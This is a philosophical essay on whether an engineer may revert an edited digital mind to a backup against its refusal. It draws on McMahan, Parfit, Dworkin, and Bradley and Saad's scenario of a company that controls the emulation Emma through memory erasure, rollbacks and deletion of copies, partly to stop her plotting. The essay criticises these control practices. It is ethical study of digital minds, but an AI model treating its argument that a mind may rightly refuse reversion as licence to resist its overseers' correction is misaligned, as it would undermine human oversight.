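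The symmetry also fails when the edit is only a five-day trial. The pre-edit mind then loses little more than five days, because the restored mind starts exactly where she stopped, but the edited self still loses the next forty years. The trial may therefore be very harmful to the edited self even if it looks harmless to the woman who volunteers for it.

### Whether a backup has interests

If the engineer restores the backup on Saturday for someone's sake, it is hard to say whose, because the backup is a file that nobody is running.

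One answer is that the backup has a present interest in running. A person in dreamless sleep has interests although she isn't conscious, and McMahan notes that her memories still connect her to her past because they remain in her brain. But a sleeping brain keeps its capacity for consciousness, while a file can't become conscious until somebody loads it onto a computer. Spare copies are another problem, because if the engineer made ten copies of the backup for safety, there would be ten interests in the same forty years, and deleting the spares would frustrate nine of them.

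More plausibly, the interest belongs to the pre-edit mind, who held it on Monday, and the file only allows it to be satisfied. She had a strong interest in the next forty years, and the engineer can still give her nearly all of what she had at stake by loading the backup. If he deletes it instead, he frustrates her interest, even though she is no longer running.

The restored mind's own interests are dependent interests, which will exist only if the engineer restores her. McMahan thinks such interests raise no special difficulty when the individual who would have them already has an interest in acquiring and satisfying them, as most people do in their own future interests. The pre-edit mind had such an interest on Monday, which gives the engineer a stronger reason to run the backup than to run a newly designed mind that would be just as happy. The additional reason comes from the pre-edit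 mind, and the restored mind has no separate complaint if he never starts her.

On Saturday, then, an interest the edited self has now conflicts with one the pre-edit mind had five days ago. The difference in date shouldn't settle the conflict by itself. If it did, the engineer could weaken the pre-edit mind's claim by editing her and waiting.

### The Divergent Lives Problem

If the engineer asks the restored Iris on Sunday whether she minds what he did, she will probably say that she is perfectly content. McMahan's argument about injuries before birth explains why her answer would be poor evidence.

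He imagines a woman whose doctor advises her early in pregnancy to take folic acid to reduce the risk of spina bifida, a condition in which part of the spine protrudes through the baby's back. She refuses and also takes daily saunas, which she knows increase the risk. Her daughter is born with severe spina bifida. If the woman had followed the advice, the same child would have been born without the condition.

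The daughter needs special treatment from birth, and her condition limits what she can do. As a result, she meets different people, has a different career, marries a different man and has different children than she otherwise would have. By adulthood, most of what she cares about would have been missing from the healthier life. She can rationally prefer her actual life even if the other would have been better, and she might say of the healthier woman, "That would not have been me!" McMahan calls this the Divergent Lives Problem.

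The mother seems to have done something clearly wrong, even though her daughter doesn't regret the result. McMahan explains this by distinguishing two senses in which an act can be worse for someone. The injury was worse for the daughter in the life-comparative sense, because it gave her a less good life as a whole. It may never have been worse for her in the interest-based sense, because the interests she came to have are better satisfied in the life she got.

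McMahan gives a more ordinary example in *It Might Have Been!*. A young philosopher applies for two jobs and is disappointed when the more prestigious department rejects her. She takes the other job, and some years later she has a child with a colleague there. She is now glad things turned out as they did. The life she missed would still have been better, but it would have contained little of what she now loves. McMahan thinks people also have less reason to regret missing a life if their character and values in it would have been unlike those they have now.

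Both considerations make it likely that the restored Iris will be content after a deep edit. The edited self's future would have contained little that she values, and she would hardly recognise the woman living it. She also doesn't remember what the edited self hoped for. She would be just as content whether the edited self had lost forty wonderful years or two mediocre ones. If the two are different individuals, her contentment is even less relevant, because it is only another person's opinion of the loss.

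The edited self's wish to continue is equally poor evidence that the edit was good for Iris. On Thursday she may say she is glad of the edit, because without it her life would be full of things that no longer interest her. The woman with spina bifida could say something similar about her injury. If the engineer left the edited self running for forty years, she would probably become gladder as she made new friends and finished more music. Whichever mind he leaves running is likely to approve of his choice, so he can't use that approval to decide between them.

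Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret* discusses the philosopher Wallace's related point that a person may be unable to regret a decision and still consider it unjustified. The edited self could therefore beg the engineer not to revert her and also tell him, without contradiction, that he should never have edited Iris. Her wish to live is good evidence of what she would lose on Saturday, but not of whether he was right to edit Iris on Monday.

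When the mother of the child with spina bifida took the risk, the fetus had almost no interests, so it is hard to find one that she frustrated. McMahan thinks this problem matters much less when someone harms an adult, because the adult already has strong interests and the harm frustrates them. Iris, unlike the fetus, already has strong interests at both the edit and the reversion. To judge the harm of each, the engineer should ask what the pre-edit mind had at stake on Monday and what the edited self had at stake on Saturday, regardless of how their successors feel about it.

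### Reverting a mind that refuses

A small harm can still be a serious wrong. McMahan thinks that killing a man with only one day left to live is seriously wrong because it fails to respect him as an autonomous person. The man's nature and capacities give him rights, and these are no weaker because he has little time left.

The review essay *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence* describes this as a two-tier account. The wrongness of killing sentient animals and severely cognitively impaired humans depends on their time-relative interests. For persons, a requirement of equal respect overrides differences in how strong those interests are.

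The edited self is a person because she can reason, make plans and think of the future as hers, even though she has existed in her new form for only five days. If the engineer explains the reversion to her on Thursday and she refuses, and it would kill her, then respect for her as a person makes it wrong to go ahead, even if she is unstable and has little at stake. The same is true after a light edit, when the restored mind might preserve 98 per cent of her and the harm to her might equal the loss of only a few months of good life.

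Her refusal still matters even if the reversion would only make her forget a week and change her tastes. A doctor wrongs a competent patient by giving her an amnesia drug she has refused, even if she forgets only a dull evening. Killing her would be a much graver wrong, so the seriousness of the engineer's act depends partly on whether she would be the same person afterwards, but in either case he overrides a competent person's decision about her own mind.

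The pre-edit mind is owed respect too. If the engineer edited Iris without asking, he wronged her, and he may feel that he owes her a restoration. But if the edited self is someone else, he would be making amends to Iris by killing someone who had no part in the wrong. If the edited self is Iris, he would be altering her mind against her will for a second time.

One might compare the edited self to a man whose captors have brainwashed him into loving them. Most people would treat him even if he objected, but this is easiest to defend when the brainwashing has damaged his judgement, so that he can't properly consider the reasons for treatment. The edited self's refusal would also count for less if the edit had damaged her judgement. But Iris's edited self can reason as well as before, and she disagrees with the pre-edit mind because she wants different things.

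### Consent before the edit and refusal after it

Now suppose that on Sunday Iris voluntarily signed an agreement that the engineer would edit her, run her for five days and then restore her, even if she objected by then. Her consent removes the complaint that he edited her against her will, but it doesn't obviously allow him to restore her if the edited self objects.

Iris's earlier agreement is not enough to justify erasing the edited self. If the edited self is a different person, Iris had no authority to consent on her behalf, just as a mother can't consent to the killing of her adult daughter. If the edited self is Iris, she has changed her mind, and a competent patient can normally withdraw consent right up to the operation, however firmly she agreed to it beforehand.

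The best argument for enforcing it is that people sometimes bind themselves because they expect their values to change. As McMahan tells it, Parfit's young Russian socialist signs away his future estates, arranges that only his wife can release him, and asks her to promise that she never will. He regards the change of values he fears as a corruption.

In an example from Ronald Dworkin that McMahan also discusses, an intellectual signs a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever becomes demented. She later develops dementia but is content. Dworkin thinks she still has a "critical interest" in not surviving in that condition. This interest comes from her earlier judgement and outweighs her interest in pleasant experiences. McMahan finds it equally plausible that survival is now in her interest, though it was rational for her to try to prevent it.

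It can be rational to bind one's later self even if it isn't right for other people to enforce the arrangement. The edited self might lose her life, whereas the Russian's older self would lose some land. Unlike Dworkin's patient, the edited self can still weigh her earlier reasons against her present ones. She may remember signing the agreement and be able to explain why she now thinks it was a mistake.

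The agreement strengthens the pre-edit mind's claim to restoration, because Iris accepted the edit only on the understanding that she would come back. If the engineer gives in to the edited self and never runs the backup, he breaks his promise and deprives Iris of the forty years she thought were safe. He can avoid wronging either of them by running both minds. They would have to share a home, some savings and an oldest friend, which would be awkward but much better than ending one of them. An engineer who isn't prepared to do this shouldn't offer the trial, since he can't know in advance whether the edited self will refuse.

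He might instead try to prevent a refusal by including in the edit a wish to be restored on Saturday. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of consent produced this way. They discuss Schwitzgebel and Garza's example of Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument designed with a longing to plunge into the sun and send back data. Although the probe joyfully endorses its mission, Bradley and Saad doubt that creating it would be acceptable, especially if the mission were trivial or the probe had no chance to reflect on its values and change them.

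An edited self who cheerfully awaits deletion at the end of a routine product test is in much the same position. Bradley and Saad add that consent at one stage doesn't guarantee consent at another when a mind changes drastically in between, so the engineer would have to keep asking. A refusal calls for less suspicion than an acceptance, because the engineer had a motive to install a willingness to be deleted but none to install an objection.

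### Emma's rollbacks and deleted copies

Bradley and Saad imagine a company, OpenMind, that makes reversion routine. It builds Emma, a brain emulation, from scans of thousands of people's brains and tests her in simulated situations. Whenever she makes a choice that its engineers dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They also erase her memory regularly when she behaves well, to keep her from plotting against them.

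The company often rolls Emma back to earlier states in which she was more productive. For many office tasks, she works best when she believes that she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday. The company also develops a way for her to create short-lived copies, each of which solves part of a problem and reports the answer. Bradley and Saad use the story to identify ten kinds of wrong, including wrongful destruction. They don't predict that a typical digital mind would have such a life.

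They remark that persons may survive some procedures, including memory erasure, but that the company routinely deletes entire copies of Emma, leaving no remnant of the past person. They conclude that the company plausibly destroys many distinct persons. The reversion partly resembles both procedures, because the engineer deletes the entire edited state but also runs a mind that shares the edited self's past up to Monday.

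We can't tell from the computer's final state which procedure the reversion resembles more. Suppose the engineer kept the edited self running and gradually removed her memories of the week, her new values and every other difference from the backup. She would end up exactly like the restored mind. If people can survive memory erasure, perhaps she would survive this. If resemblance is enough, the gradual method harms her no less than deletion does. If dependence matters, the gradual method might save her from dying. After a deep edit, though, it would still remove most of what she cares about and leave her, like the patient who takes the Cure, with little stake in the life that follows.

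Bradley and Saad also consider whether the company could claim self-defence, since an emulation with the wrong goals might be dangerous. They answer that many of the deleted Emmas posed no threat, and that the company created whatever danger there was. An engineer whose edit made Iris violent would have to stop her from hurting people, but he could do that by pausing her and storing her state.

The company could also try to compensate Emma by giving her a lot of pleasure. Bradley and Saad reply that pleasure doesn't generally undo a wrong, and that it can't compensate across different lives, just as a thief doesn't repay his victim by giving a stranger a generous present. Even if the edited self has a partial stake in the restored mind's happiness, that happiness doesn't cancel the wrong of ignoring her refusal.

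Bradley and Saad think that regular backups of Emma would reduce wrongful destruction but increase wrongful creation. They also ask how often the company should make the backups and what would stop someone from eventually destroying them. Iris's single backup protects only the pre-edit mind, because the engineer made it before the edited self existed.

The restored mind has a claim of her own once she is running. Emma's imaginary holiday is part of a wider pattern of deception that Bradley and Saad count as a separate wrong. The restored Iris also wakes up with a false belief, that it is still Monday. The engineer should tell her the date and what happened during the missing week. She will need to know whether the edited self gave away her savings or quarrelled with her oldest friend.
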